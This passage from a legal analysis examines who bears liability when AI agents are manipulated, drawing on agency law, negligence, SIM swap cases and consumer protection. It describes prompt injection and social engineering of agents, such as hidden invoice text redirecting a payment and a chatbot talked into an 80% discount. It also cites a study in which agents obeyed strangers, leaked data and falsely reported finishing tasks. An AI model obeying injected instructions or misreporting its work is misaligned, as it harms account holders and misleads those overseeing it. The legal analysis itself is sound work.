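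DLA Piper had found no similar US decision by June 2026. An American court would probably reach the same results through attribution, and the analogy with apparent authority would help it distinguish a support agent from a general chatbot.

### Mistakes in automated contracts

Even if attribution makes a grant the deployer's own act, the deployer may argue that the grant was a mistake. *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a decision of Singapore's Court of Appeal, is the leading case on mistakes in contracts made by software.

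Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using an automated program. After Quoine failed to update part of its systems, the exchange ran short of orders. Its software then bought the cryptocurrency ether from B2C2 for two other customers, at about 250 times the market price. B2C2's programmer had set that price for use when market data ran out. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

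Under Singapore's common law, one side's mistake about a fundamental term makes a contract void only if the other side actually knew of it. The trading programs had no knowledge of their own, so the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not known that anyone would trade under a mistake and had not set the price to exploit such a mistake. The majority also held that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contracts. Quoine was therefore liable for breach of contract.

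Jonathan Mance dissented. In his view, the court should have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and he believed such a trader would have recognised a serious error at once.

The ruling concerned deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. A language model may give different outputs, and no programmer chooses its individual replies. But a manipulated grant avoids the hardest part of *Quoine*, because the agent is dealing with a person. If he knew that the deployer did not mean to give him that access, the deployer can prove the kind of knowledge that the company Quoine could not prove.

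### What the manipulator can keep

An impostor who persuades a support agent to reset a password may correctly believe that the agent has the power to reset passwords, but he knows that the deployer wants it to do so only for account holders. He does not believe, and could not reasonably believe, that the agent is allowed to let him in, so apparent authority gives him no right to stay in the account.

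Actual authority would not help the impostor either. Under § 2.01, actual authority depends on the employee's belief, so a human employee who honestly and reasonably took him for the owner might have had it. The company could still undo what she did because he lied to her. The deployer of an AI agent can likewise lock him out and reclaim any refund.

A manipulator may point to a transcript in which the AI agent assured him that it was authorized to help. If an employee had said this, the assurance alone would not bind her employer, because she cannot create her own apparent authority. But if the software is part of the company's website, as in *Moffatt*, its assurance is arguably the company's own statement. Taken literally, this theory of the software as a tool would let a manipulator create apparent authority by getting the software to assert it. The requirement of reasonable belief prevents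 this, because he cannot reasonably rely on an assurance he obtained by deceit.

A customer's claim is harder to dismiss if they haggled without lying. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts an anonymous post from February 2026 about a small British business. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it to 80 percent. The chatbot produced a coupon code, but the ordering system rejected it, so the customer paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. The business cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

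The business gave the chatbot some appearance of authority by using it to deal with customers on its website. But even if the customer believed the discount was genuine, that belief was probably not reasonable, because the discount was so large, took an hour of pressure to obtain and did not work at the checkout.

In the English contract case *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers offered hare skins at a price per pound when they meant the same price per piece, which would have come to far more. The buyer could not enforce the deal because he must have known of the mistake. That reasoning also protects the business if the customer knew it would never agree to 80 percent off.

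Hinojosa argues that businesses should have to honour their chatbots' promises, because they choose and control the software while customers cannot tell which promises it has authority to make. The argument is persuasive for a customer who accepts a 10 percent discount that the chatbot offers unprompted. It is much weaker for a customer who spends an hour talking the chatbot into one, and Hinojosa concedes that this customer's conduct made the case more straightforward.

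### Outsiders who rely in good faith

Suppose a manipulator tricks a company's AI purchasing agent into ordering laptops for delivery to an address he controls. The supplier, which has filled many orders from the same system and does not know about the trick, sends the laptops. The company set up the system to place orders, so if this order looked ordinary, the supplier can probably make the company pay, whether the court relies on attribution or on apparent authority.

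The supplier's case weakens if the order should have made it suspicious. Under § 3.11 of the Restatement, apparent authority lasts only as long as the outsider can reasonably believe the agent is authorized. The supplier might need to phone to confirm before filling an order for ten times the usual quantity, to be shipped to a new address in another country.

An outsider can sometimes recover even when the supposed principal did nothing to create the appearance of authority. Section 2.05 covers a person who carelessly causes an outsider to believe that a transaction is on her behalf, or who knows of that belief and takes no reasonable steps to correct it. If a hijacker uses a shop's Instagram account to sell goods that do not exist, the shop has not authorized him. But if the shop learns that its customers are paying him and does not warn them when it easily could, it may be liable to those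 who pay later.

Someone who buys a hijacked account is in a weaker position. The hijacker claims to own the account rather than to represent its owner, so apparent authority does not apply. A seller normally cannot transfer rights he does not have. American sales law makes an exception for some innocent buyers of goods that the seller obtained from the owner by fraud. But an account is a contractual right to use a service, not a good, and the account holder never agreed to part with it. Instagram's terms also forbid selling accounts or usernames. The buyer will probably lose the account and have only a claim against the hijacker.

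The buyer might argue that Meta made the hijacker look like the owner by giving him control of the account. This argument is weak because control shows only that someone can log in. The buyer would have a better claim if he had asked Meta's assistant whether the hijacker owned the account and it had wrongly said yes. Even then, his claim would be for a misstatement, so he might recover the price he paid but not keep the account.

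### Torts committed with apparent authority

If an employee had given the buyer that answer, § 7.08 of the Restatement could apply. It makes a principal liable for a tort that an agent commits in dealing with an outsider, if actions the agent takes with apparent authority constitute the tort or let the agent conceal it. Fraud and misrepresentation are typical examples. The principal can be liable even if the agent did not mean to serve it. Under § 7.07, by contrast, an employer is not liable for an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

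The Supreme Court applied a similar principle in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). Volunteers who helped run an engineering society's safety code sent a letter on its letterhead that cast doubt on a small company's boiler device, to benefit a competitor. The Court held the society liable under antitrust law, even though it gained nothing, because its name gave the letter its influence.

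A manipulator could exploit a company's name in much the same way by persuading the company's AI agent to vouch for him. But § 7.08 applies only when an agent has committed a tort, and software owes nobody a duty and has no intention to defraud. An outsider who relied on the agent's false statement would have to treat it as the company's own and show, as in *Moffatt*, that the company was careless.

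An employer can be liable under § 7.08 for an employee's misrepresentation even if it selected and supervised her carefully, but a deployer that took the same care with an AI agent might owe nothing. Kolt quotes Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. A court could close this gap in liability by asking whether the AI agent's statement would have been a tort if an employee had made it.

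### A bank instructed by a customer's deceived agent

When an AI agent works for a bank's customer, the bank may be the innocent outsider. Suppose a customer lets an AI agent pay her bills, and hidden instructions in a false invoice lead the agent to order a £20,000 transfer to a stranger. The bank receives what looks like an ordinary instruction and pays.

In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out a customer's clear instruction and owes no duty to question whether the payment is wise. Fraudsters had persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband in 2018 to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates, and she gave Barclays the instructions herself. The court allowed her to pursue only a claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recover the money.

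Lord Leggatt treated instructions from a customer's agent as a separate case. An agent has no actual authority to defraud the customer. If the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that the agent is doing so, it cannot rely on the agent's apparent authority either, and must check that the customer authorized the payment.

It isn't clear which of these rules covers an AI agent. If a court treats the software as only a tool, the bank will argue that it received the customer's own instruction and had to pay. On that view, the customer would have less protection when her software is deceived than when her bookkeeper is dishonest. If the court instead treats the software like a human agent, the bank must make inquiries once it has reason to be suspicious.

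The tool argument goes too far if it equates the customer with Philipp. Philipp was deceived, but she wanted the bank to make the payments, whereas the customer with the AI agent never wanted this one. The bank's real argument is that the customer made the software's instructions look like her own by giving it her credentials. Because that argument rests on appearances, it should fail if the bank had good reason to doubt that the instructions were hers.

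How the manipulator deceived the AI agent may matter too. A bookkeeper who honestly and reasonably mistakes a false invoice for a genuine one probably has actual authority to pay it, since paying invoices is her job. A court could say the same of an AI agent that pays a convincing false bill. The case is different if hidden text makes the agent ignore the customer's instructions, because the payment then falls outside anything the customer asked it to do. In either case, the customer may have a separate right to a refund under payment legislation.

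### Whether agency law fits AI agents

Scholars disagree about how far courts should apply agency law to software. Kolt reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not currently legal agents, and uses agency law only to analyse the problems these systems raise. He points out that the Restatement cites a single article for its position and ignores earlier scholars who disagreed. One of them, John Fischer, argued in 1997 that a computer used like a human agent should receive the same legal treatment. Matthew Scherer later added that agency law already expects agents to use discretion, and sometimes to disobey.

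Among the critics Kolt cites, Shawn Bayern thinks agency law needlessly complicates the treatment of unexpected acts by software. Matthew Oliver objects that companies could reduce their liability by supervising their AI agents less, because a principal's liability for an agent's torts depends partly on how much control the principal has. A 2025 California statute, AB 316, limits a related defence. According to DLA Piper, it prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

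Riedl and Desai emphasise that the law controls human agents partly by making them pay. If a principal sets a limit of $100 and the agent spends $150, the agent may owe the extra $50. Financial liability does not control software this way. They still find agency law useful because it deals with loyalty and the interests of outsiders, which computer scientists have largely neglected when designing AI agents.

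These objections are much stronger against actual authority than against apparent authority. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, which makes little sense for software. Apparent authority depends on what the principal did and what the outsider believed, both of whom are people or companies. Section 2.03 refers to "an agent or other actor", though DeMott's view that only persons can be agents suggests that the drafters did not have software in mind. A court can therefore borrow the apparent authority test without deciding that an AI agent has a mind or legal rights.

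A court will often reach the same result under apparent authority as under ordinary contract law, because both protect an outsider's reasonable understanding. The choice may matter more when someone gives an AI agent information. Agency law generally treats a principal as knowing what its agent learns in the course of the job. If an account holder tells a company's AI support agent that a hijacker has taken her account, applying that rule by analogy would mean that the company knows from that moment. If the AI is treated as a tool instead, the company could argue that it has only received a message that nobody has read, but this argument is unattractive because the company chose to have software read its messages.

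## Negligence of the deployer

A deployer can usually lock out a manipulator and cancel whatever its agent granted, but this does not compensate an account holder who has already lost money or private messages. To succeed in negligence against the deployer, the account holder must prove a duty of care, a breach, causation and a loss that the law compensates. The deployer will argue that a criminal, not the company, caused the harm. This defence mainly concerns duty and causation, but the best-documented claim of this kind failed because of the type of loss involved.

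### When a business must guard against a stranger's crime

The law does not generally require people to protect others from crime. Someone who sees a burglar climbing through a neighbour's window is not liable to the neighbour for doing nothing. The main exceptions are for defendants who have a special relationship with the victim and those whose own conduct gave the criminal the opportunity.

English courts have held that a business can owe a duty to protect others from crimes by third parties. Walker Morris' *Duty of care to protect customers* describes a claim against the Cumberland Hotel in London by three sisters whom an intruder robbed and attacked with a hammer in their room. The High Court held that the hotel owed its guests reasonable care against such crimes, but the sisters lost because the hotel had taken that care. Estates Gazette's *Sandhu Menswear Co Ltd v Woolworths plc* reports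 a neighbouring tenant's successful claim over a fire that arsonists started in waste Woolworths had piled up outside its storage unit.

The leading American decision on stolen data, Justice Baer's opinion in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), relies on the second exception. UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital operator, required its staff to supply their social security numbers, tax forms and bank details. According to the employees' complaint, thieves took the records of all 62,000 current and former employees and used some to file false tax returns.

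The lower courts had found no duty. The trial judge feared hundreds of thousands of lawsuits and saw no accepted standard for judging data security. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court disagreed. It applied the existing duty of anyone who acts to take reasonable care not to expose others to an unreasonable risk. UPMC had acted by collecting the data and storing it on a system connected to the internet, allegedly without proper encryption, firewalls or authentication. UPMC owed this duty even though a third party stole the data, because its own conduct had created the risk of theft. Baer contrasted UPMC with a landlord, who normally does nothing to create the danger that a criminal will attack a tenant.

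This reasoning applies at least as well to an AI agent. A deployer that gives software the power to reset passwords has created a new way into its customers' accounts. Unlike Instagram's users, UPMC's employees had to hand over their data to keep their jobs. But the court based the duty on collecting and storing the data, which Instagram also does.

*Dittman* binds only Pennsylvania's courts, and the judges assumed that the employees' allegations were true because the case had not reached trial. Ropes & Gray (2019) described it as the first state supreme court decision to recognise such a duty. The Washington Legal Foundation (2019), which campaigns for business interests, pointed out that intermediate appeal courts in other states had already refused to recognise one. One in Illinois, for example, refused to create a duty after a mailing disclosed the details of more than 1,700 former Chicago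 school employees.

### The English answer

An English judge rejected a similar claim in *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021). Hackers had installed malicious software on 5,930 tills at the electronics retailer DSG and may have reached the data of about 14 million people. Warren, a customer, claimed up to £5,000 for distress. The law firm Proskauer gives two reasons why the negligence claim failed. Data protection legislation already governed DSG's security, so the judge saw no need for a parallel duty in negligence. Also, a claimant cannot sue in negligence for distress that falls short of a psychiatric illness.

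An account holder who has lost money can overcome the second objection but not the first, so her main English claim will be under data protection law. That law does not necessarily impose a stricter standard. In *DSG Retail Limited v Information Commissioner*, a 2026 Court of Appeal case about the same breach, Lord Justice Warby described the statutory duty as one to take proportionate steps, not to guarantee a result (Peykova, 2026).

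Warren had also claimed for breach of confidence and misuse of private information, two wrongs that do not depend on carelessness. Both claims failed because they require the defendant to do something with the information, and DSG had only failed to keep hackers out. A barristers' note by 4 Pump Court quotes the judge's view that misuse may be unintentional but still requires "a positive action".

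In the High Court case *Danielle Raine v JD Wetherspoon Plc* (2025), the claimant's abusive former partner telephoned the pub where she used to work. He was in custody but posed as a police officer and persuaded staff to give him her mother's number. The law firm BCLP notes that the staff had received training on this kind of deception and had a policy of referring such calls to head office. The company was liable for misuse of private information and breach of confidence, as well as under data protection law, according to Simkins' *Pub in breach of privacy, confidence and data laws over oral disclosure* (2025).

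*Raine* is a better guide than *Warren* when an AI agent reads a customer's records to an impostor, because the deployer's software has disclosed the information. A court that treats the software's output as the company's own act will probably see this as a positive action. Sending a reset link is harder to classify. It is an act, but the link contains nothing private, and the intruder then takes the messages himself, much as DSG's hackers did.

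### SIM swaps

The closest American comparison is the SIM swap at a phone company. A thief has a customer's number moved to a SIM card in his own phone, then receives the codes and password-reset messages meant for her. The number, like a reset link, is valuable mainly because it gives access to something else.

Michael Terpin, a cryptocurrency investor, was the victim of two SIM swaps at AT&T. After impostors obtained his number in 2017, AT&T put a six-digit code on his account and a fraud warning in his file. In 2018 a teenager named Ellis Pinsky bribed a worker at an AT&T-authorized shop to bypass the code. Pinsky reset Terpin's passwords, searched his online storage and found the credentials for his digital wallets in a trash folder. He took cryptocurrency that Terpin valued at $24 million.

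Terpin sued AT&T for that sum, plus up to $216 million in punitive damages. The Ninth Circuit decided what remained of the case in *Terpin v. AT&T Mobility LLC* (2024), with Judge Desai writing the opinion.

| Claim | Outcome on appeal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deceit by concealment | Failed | AT&T had said it could not guarantee security, so it had no duty to add that staff could bypass the code |
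| Fraudulent misrepresentation | Failed | Terpin alleged nothing to suggest that AT&T never meant to provide the extra security |
| Punitive damages | Failed | Terpin alleged no malice, oppression or fraud by a senior officer |
| Breach of contract | Failed | The customer agreement excluded consequential losses, the only kind he claimed |
| Negligence, including hiring, training and supervision | Failed | Economic loss rule |
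| Declaration that the agreement was unenforceable | Failed | Terpin had not answered AT&T's arguments on it in the trial court |
| Federal Communications Act | Survived | A jury could find that the swap gave hackers access to protected customer information |

The surviving claim depends on a statute that requires telecommunications carriers to protect information about how customers use their service, and that lets customers sue. Most deployers of AI agents have no such duty, and a customer with only Terpin's other claims would have lost the whole case.

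The case then returned to the trial judge in the US District Court for the Central District of California, who considered in *Terpin v. AT&T Mobility, LLC* (2025) whether AT&T was responsible for the bribed worker's conduct. Under the Act, a carrier is liable for what its employees do within the scope of their employment. The parties treated the worker as AT&T's employee, but he had taken the bribe for himself, falsified records and served no purpose of AT&T's, so AT&T was not liable for his conduct. AT&T could still be liable for its own conduct, including any failure to stop staff from bypassing the identity check. The judge set a jury trial for 3 March 2026.

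A worker who makes an honest mistake is in a different position from one who takes a bribe. The judge cited *Williams v. AT&T Mobility* (2020), in which a North Carolina court treated staff who made SIM swaps for impostors as acting within the scope of their employment, because they were trying to serve AT&T. A deceived AI agent resembles those staff because it takes no bribe and is doing its ordinary job, though badly.

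The law treats employees and AI agents differently. An employer is automatically liable for an employee's negligence at work, a rule called vicarious liability. Clorox, for instance, could sue its contractor Cognizant over help-desk staff who allegedly gave passwords to an impostor. An AI agent is not an employee and cannot be negligent, so the account holder must show that the deployer's people were careless in choosing, setting up, testing or supervising it. A company could therefore owe less after replacing staff with equally fallible software, a result Ayres and Balkin want courts to prevent.

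Another victim, Josh Jones, lost cryptocurrency then worth nearly $37 million to a 17-year-old Canadian and an accomplice in February 2020, according to PhoneArena's *A court document T-Mobile didn't want customers to see*. His lawyers, Greenberg Glusker (2025), announced in March 2025 that an arbitrator had awarded him $33 million against T-Mobile, his phone company. The arbitrator found a violation of the Federal Communications Act, according to the Daily Journal's *Greenberg Glusker secures $33M award from T-Mobile in SIM swap* (2025).

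The award shows how much a single takeover can cost a company, but it is weak authority for claims about AI agents. Arbitration awards set no precedent, and this one again relied on the carriers' statute. The takeover may not have involved persuasion, since SecurityWeek reported that T-Mobile said someone had got into its systems and used them to make the swap.

### Breach and the cost of another check

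A deployer that owes a duty breaches it by taking less care than a reasonable business would. American lawyers often explain this with Judge Learned Hand's formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was ashore. Under the formula, omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so it is more useful to compare the burden with the expected loss the precaution would prevent.

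Suppose a company's AI agent handles 5,000,000 account recovery requests a year and a second identity check is available.

| Item | Yearly figure |
|---|---|
| Takeovers, at 0.02% of requests | 1,000 |
| Loss from takeovers, at $600 each | $600,000 |
| Loss the second check would prevent, at 90% | $540,000 |
| Cost of running the check | $400,000 |
| Inconvenience to users, at 5 cents per request | $250,000 |
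| Cost including inconvenience | $650,000 |

The check costs $400,000 and saves $540,000, so leaving it out looks negligent if only the company's own costs count. Once the users' inconvenience is included, the check costs $110,000 more than it saves, and leaving it out looks reasonable. The company may raise this point because courts do consider the usefulness of what a precaution would impede. The outcome then depends on whether a few seconds of a user's time are worth more than 2.8 cents per request, and no witness can say with confidence whether the right figure is two cents or five.

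The $600 average loss is just as uncertain. If it were $725, the check would be worth its cost even counting the inconvenience. An average taken from ordinary years may also leave out rare disasters. One loss of Terpin's size every 20 years would add $1.2 million a year to the expected loss, twice as much as all the other takeovers combined. If the company counts only stolen money, its estimate also leaves out the privacy of people's messages.

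The claimant can also choose which precaution to argue for. Suppose the company could check only the riskiest tenth of requests and still prevent 80% of the loss, or $480,000, while the cost of inconvenience fell to $25,000. Even if running the check still cost the full $400,000, leaving it out would look negligent again. A claimant's expert will therefore look for a narrow, cheap check rather than defend the most burdensome one.

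The claimant has the burden of proof, but the figures she needs come from the company's records: the number of requests, the known takeovers, the results of any tests and the price of the alternatives. She will usually have to obtain them through the court. Even the company's figures may be unreliable. For example, Meta could not tell how many of the supposed intruders on Instagram were really the account owners.

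Few juries do this arithmetic. Judges usually ask them what a reasonable company would have done, and English courts use no formula when they weigh the likelihood and seriousness of harm against the burden of avoiding it. One moral objection to the formula is that it can deny a person compensation for her lost savings because other people were spared a small nuisance. This objection is weaker when the same customers bear both the risk and the nuisance than when the takeovers mainly affect a few people, such as those with valuable account names.

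Industry practice is relevant but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that could have warned of a storm, although few tugs then carried them. A deployer therefore cannot defend itself just by showing that its competitors' agents have the same weakness. Official guidance may also help show what reasonable care required.

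### Whether a known weakness makes deployment careless

A company is not negligent for failing to guard against something it had no reason to expect. Deployers will find it hard to argue that they had no reason to expect persuasion. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote in an account of its browser agent's defences that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It compared the problem to scams and social engineering, which trick people.

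Experiments support the warning. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to misuse six AI agents that had email accounts, stored files and a shared chat service. In some cases, agents obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive information, accepted a false claim to be the owner, or reported finishing tasks they had not finished. The agents also resisted several attempts, for example by refusing to help with forged email.

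The study is good evidence that such harm was foreseeable from early 2026, but poor evidence of how often it happens. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, and a single success is enough to show that one exists. The agents they tested were personal assistants with unusually broad powers, in some cases full administrative control of their machines, while a support agent may be able to do only a few things. A claimant can use the study to show that a deployer should have expected persuasion, but not to establish the 0.02% probability used in the Hand formula.

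A company that deploys an agent with a known weakness must take precautions in proportion to the risk. The deployment itself would be careless only if no affordable precaution could reduce that risk to a reasonable level. Banks, for example, know that impostors sometimes fool their staff, but nobody calls it negligent to employ tellers. A fair assessment would also compare the agent with the human service it replaced, which let some impostors in and perhaps kept more owners out than the agent does.

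A duty of care need not prevent all harm, as Judge Musmanno rightly said in his dissent in *Dittman*. The majority of the intermediate appeal court declined to make employers pay for better security because there was "no true way to prevent data breaches altogether". By that reasoning, a company that fails to prevent persuasion has done nothing wrong if nobody can prevent it. But in the example above, the second check prevents 900 takeovers a year, even though it misses another 100.

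A deployer can limit what an agent is able to do in ways that work even if the agent is completely deceived. This is another problem with both arguments, which assume that the only safeguard is an agent that nobody can persuade. Conventional software can refuse to send a password reset link anywhere except the address on file, whatever the agent requests. Other limits might cap refunds, send unusual requests to an employee, or delay changes to an account's email address while the company sends a warning to the old address.

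The claimant's strongest case for breach is that the company gave the agent more power than the job required, because she can prove this without showing that the company could have built a better language model. According to Meta's explanation of the Instagram takeovers, Meta had decided to limit its agent's power in this way but failed to make the limit work.

Limits on an agent's discretion can also shut out legitimate customers. Those who have lost their email account as well as their password cannot use a reset link sent to the old address, and they are among those who most need help. A deployer might reasonably give its agent more discretion in these cases, with a slower process or a human decision. Giving the agent the same discretion over every request, including those from customers who could have used the old address, is much harder to justify.

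### When the manipulator's crime breaks the chain

The claimant must next show that the breach caused her loss. She must prove that the loss would not have happened if the deployer had taken care, and that the breach and the loss are connected closely enough for the law to hold the deployer responsible.

The first requirement can defeat the claims of people harmed by real carelessness. If the missing check would have stopped 90% of takeovers, each victim can argue that it would probably have stopped hers. Suppose instead that the check would have cost $50,000 and prevented 40% of takeovers, saving $240,000. Leaving it out was negligent, but there is only a 40% chance that it would have stopped any particular victim's takeover, and the law requires more than 50%. She needs evidence about her own case, such as logs showing that the check would have caught the takeover. If Meta's explanation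 is right, its users should not have this difficulty, because a working comparison of the two addresses would have rejected the request.

The second requirement is what American courts call proximate cause. Here the deployer can argue that the criminal alone is responsible. Under § 448 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, quoted in *Dittman*, a third person's intentional crime normally replaces the defendant's earlier negligence as the legal cause of the harm, unless the defendant realised, or should have realised, that it was creating an opportunity for such a crime. Identity checks exist mainly to stop impostors, so a deployer that leaves one out can hardly call the deception unexpected.

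The 2025 *Terpin* order shows how this works with a much longer chain of events. AT&T listed what had made the theft possible, including the bribe, Terpin's failure to use a second login step on his email, two malfunctioning Microsoft products and the passwords he had pasted into an unsecured file. The judge agreed that a jury could find the chain too long, but a jury could also find the connection direct, because the purpose of taking the phone number was to get into Terpin's accounts and steal from him.

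AT&T's own warnings counted against it. Its training materials and a customer blog had described the financial dangers of SIM swaps, and it had already given Terpin extra protection. The court concluded that the danger "was not just foreseeable; AT&T foresaw it". A deployer that warns customers about impostors, or records successful tricks during testing, may likewise create evidence for a claimant. Stopping testing for that reason would be a mistake, since ignorance of a widely known danger is also evidence of carelessness.

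The proximate cause requirement excludes claims by people harmed only indirectly. The US District Court for the Central District of California gave the example of creditors whom Terpin could no longer pay. A follower who sends money to a hijacked Instagram account has a better claim than those creditors, because hijackers often take accounts to deceive the owner's followers. The follower would still have to persuade a court that the deployer owed a duty to someone who may never have dealt with it.

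In *Terpin*, the judge applied these rules to a statutory claim and asked how closely the harm was connected to what the statute prohibits. Courts use much the same tests of foreseeability and directness in negligence cases, but an account holder's negligence claim may not reach a jury.

### Losses that the law does not compensate

Under the economic loss rule, a claimant often cannot recover in negligence for a financial loss that does not result from personal injury or property damage. States differ on how far the rule extends, so the outcome of a claim over an AI agent can depend on which state's law applies.

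In California, the rule bars a negligence claim for a financial loss that arises from the parties' contract. Desai applied it to Terpin because AT&T held his information as his phone company, and its privacy policy had promised the security he said it owed him. Her reasons for the rule included letting parties settle in advance who will bear which risks and preventing claimants from using tort law to get around the limits in a contract.

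Terpin objected that he had never negotiated those limits, since AT&T offered the agreement on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. The court answered that the rule has purposes beyond protecting negotiated bargains, which seems unsatisfying when a company both wrote the terms and controlled the security. Terpin also argued that the Federal Communications Act gave AT&T a duty outside the contract, but the court refused to convert that federal duty into one under California negligence law. The terms may still be open to challenge as unfair, because Terpin lost that argument by failing to develop it on appeal.

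In *Dittman*, by contrast, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a claimant may recover purely financial losses if the defendant broke a duty that exists independently of any contract, and that the duty to store data carefully is such a duty. The same account holder with the same loss might therefore have a claim in Pennsylvania but not in California. A deployer may try to avoid such a claim by choosing California law in its terms of service.

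California's rule on contracting parties does not apply to a relying third party who has no contract with the deployer. But courts in the United States and England have long been reluctant to make a defendant liable for the purely financial losses of strangers, because one mistake could lead to claims by an unlimited number of people.

A claimant in US federal court also needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that entitles her to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit reporting company had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list that included terrorists. The company had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Supreme Court held that those people could sue for damages. The other 6,332 could not, because neither an error that stayed in the company's files nor the risk that it might later spread was a concrete injury.

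Under the ruling, some victims of the Instagram takeovers could show an injury more easily than others. If a hijacker stole a user's money, she has an obvious injury. If an intruder read her messages, she probably has one too, since American law has long treated prying into private affairs as a wrong. If the intruder reset her password but never got in, she may have only a risk of harm. The difficult cases are those in which an intruder got in but Meta did not know what he had viewed. Those users might argue that the entry itself invaded their privacy.

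*TransUnion* does not bind state courts when they apply their own rules on who may sue. In *Dittman*, a state case, the proposed claimants included employees who alleged only an increased risk of identity theft. But a claimant who has standing must still prove a loss that negligence law recognises, and a risk that never leads to harm often does not qualify.

### The account holder's own fault

England and most American states reduce damages in proportion to the claimant's share of the blame. A few states still deny any compensation to a claimant whose carelessness contributed to the loss.

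As Terpin shows, a defendant will look for the plaintiff's own security lapses. The plaintiff in that case did not use a second login step on his email account and had copied the passwords to his digital wallets into an ordinary text file. The judge left it to the jury to decide whether these lapses weakened the causal connection. Meta has a simpler argument against the affected Instagram users, who had left two-factor authentication off.

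The owner's failure to turn on the second login step should reduce her damages only modestly in most cases. She did not choose the support agent, could not inspect it and had no reason to suspect that it might send her reset link to a stranger. Meta had also decided to make the second step optional. If it was unreasonable for a user to go without that step, it was arguably also unreasonable for the company to give its agent power over accounts that lacked it. The case for a larger reduction is stronger if the account was valuable, the company had urged the owner to add the step and she had ignored the warnings.

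### Liability without an autonomy defence

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred deployers from arguing in their defence that their software, not the company, was responsible for what it did. Deployers have sometimes suggested this.

Under AB 316, a company can no longer use "the agent did it" as a defense, but it can still argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen what the agent would do. The statute also expressly lets defendants dispute causation and point to other people's fault. It creates no new duty, leaves the economic loss rule in place and does not invalidate contractual limits on liability. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that the statute does not specify how to divide responsibility among the user, the developer and the design of the system.

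AB 316 bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but a deployer would have little use for that defence in a persuasion case. Its best argument is that a criminal was directing the agent, so the agent was not acting autonomously. AB 316 allows this argument because it concerns another person's fault.

In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has reached a similar position without legislation. The taskforce is a group of legal experts that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. Its draft statement on AI harms, issued for consultation in early 2026, starts from the premise that an AI system has no legal personality, so the system cannot be liable itself and no company can be vicariously liable for it. Those who develop and use the system answer for their own conduct under ordinary rules, especially negligence. They cannot escape liability by blaming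 the machine, but English claimants cannot hold a company vicariously liable for deceived software as they may be able to for deceived staff. Since *Warren* restricts negligence claims where data protection law applies, the ordinary rules offer an account holder less than they might offer, say, a patient injured by a medical AI system.

Some proposals would make deployers or developers strictly liable, so a claimant would not have to prove carelessness. This would largely solve the problem of proof in account takeovers. A company that had to pay the whole $600,000 a year would compare that sum with the price of a second check using its own records, and no court would have to estimate the figures. The company would also have reason to consider inconvenience to users, because annoyed customers leave. However, account holders might take less care of their own security unless a court could still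 reduce their damages. Strict liability would not by itself make financial losses recoverable, so a legislature would have to deal with the economic loss rule separately.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a more limited change, a directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025.

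Yao keeps negligence but proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. A system that meets it would check its actions against its limits, disclose its uncertainty, confirm its course as it proceeds and keep a log usable as evidence. Yao developed the proposal mainly from cases in which no outsider had manipulated the agent. In one, an agent asked to arrange meetings at Davos agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs while its user slept. Asking the user to confirm would have prevented that, but it would not prevent an account takeover, because the person in the conversation is the manipulator and would confirm. The agent would have to ask the account holder, through contact details the company already had. In either case, an account holder who obtained the log could use it to find out what had gone wrong.

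## Consumer protection and data protection duties

Negligence law leaves many account holders without compensation, either because they cannot prove carelessness or because it does not cover their kind of loss. Consumer protection and data protection statutes fill part of this gap. Some let a regulator act even if no account holder could win in court, and the European Union's data protection law requires the company to prove that its security was adequate.

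### Unfairness and deception under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if a company's statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

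A practice can be unfair even if the company said nothing false. Under 15 U.S.C. § 45(n), which Congress added in 1994, the FTC must prove three things:

1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Account holders cannot sue under section 5, and the FTC has limited power to get money for them. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not recover consumers' losses through section 13(b), its usual route into federal court. The FTC can still seek that money by a slower route, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which is hard when the cause was a coding mistake. A first case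 over poor security therefore tends to end in an order controlling the company's conduct, often for 20 years. The company can be fined more than $50,000 for each violation of the order.

### How unfairness became a duty of reasonable security

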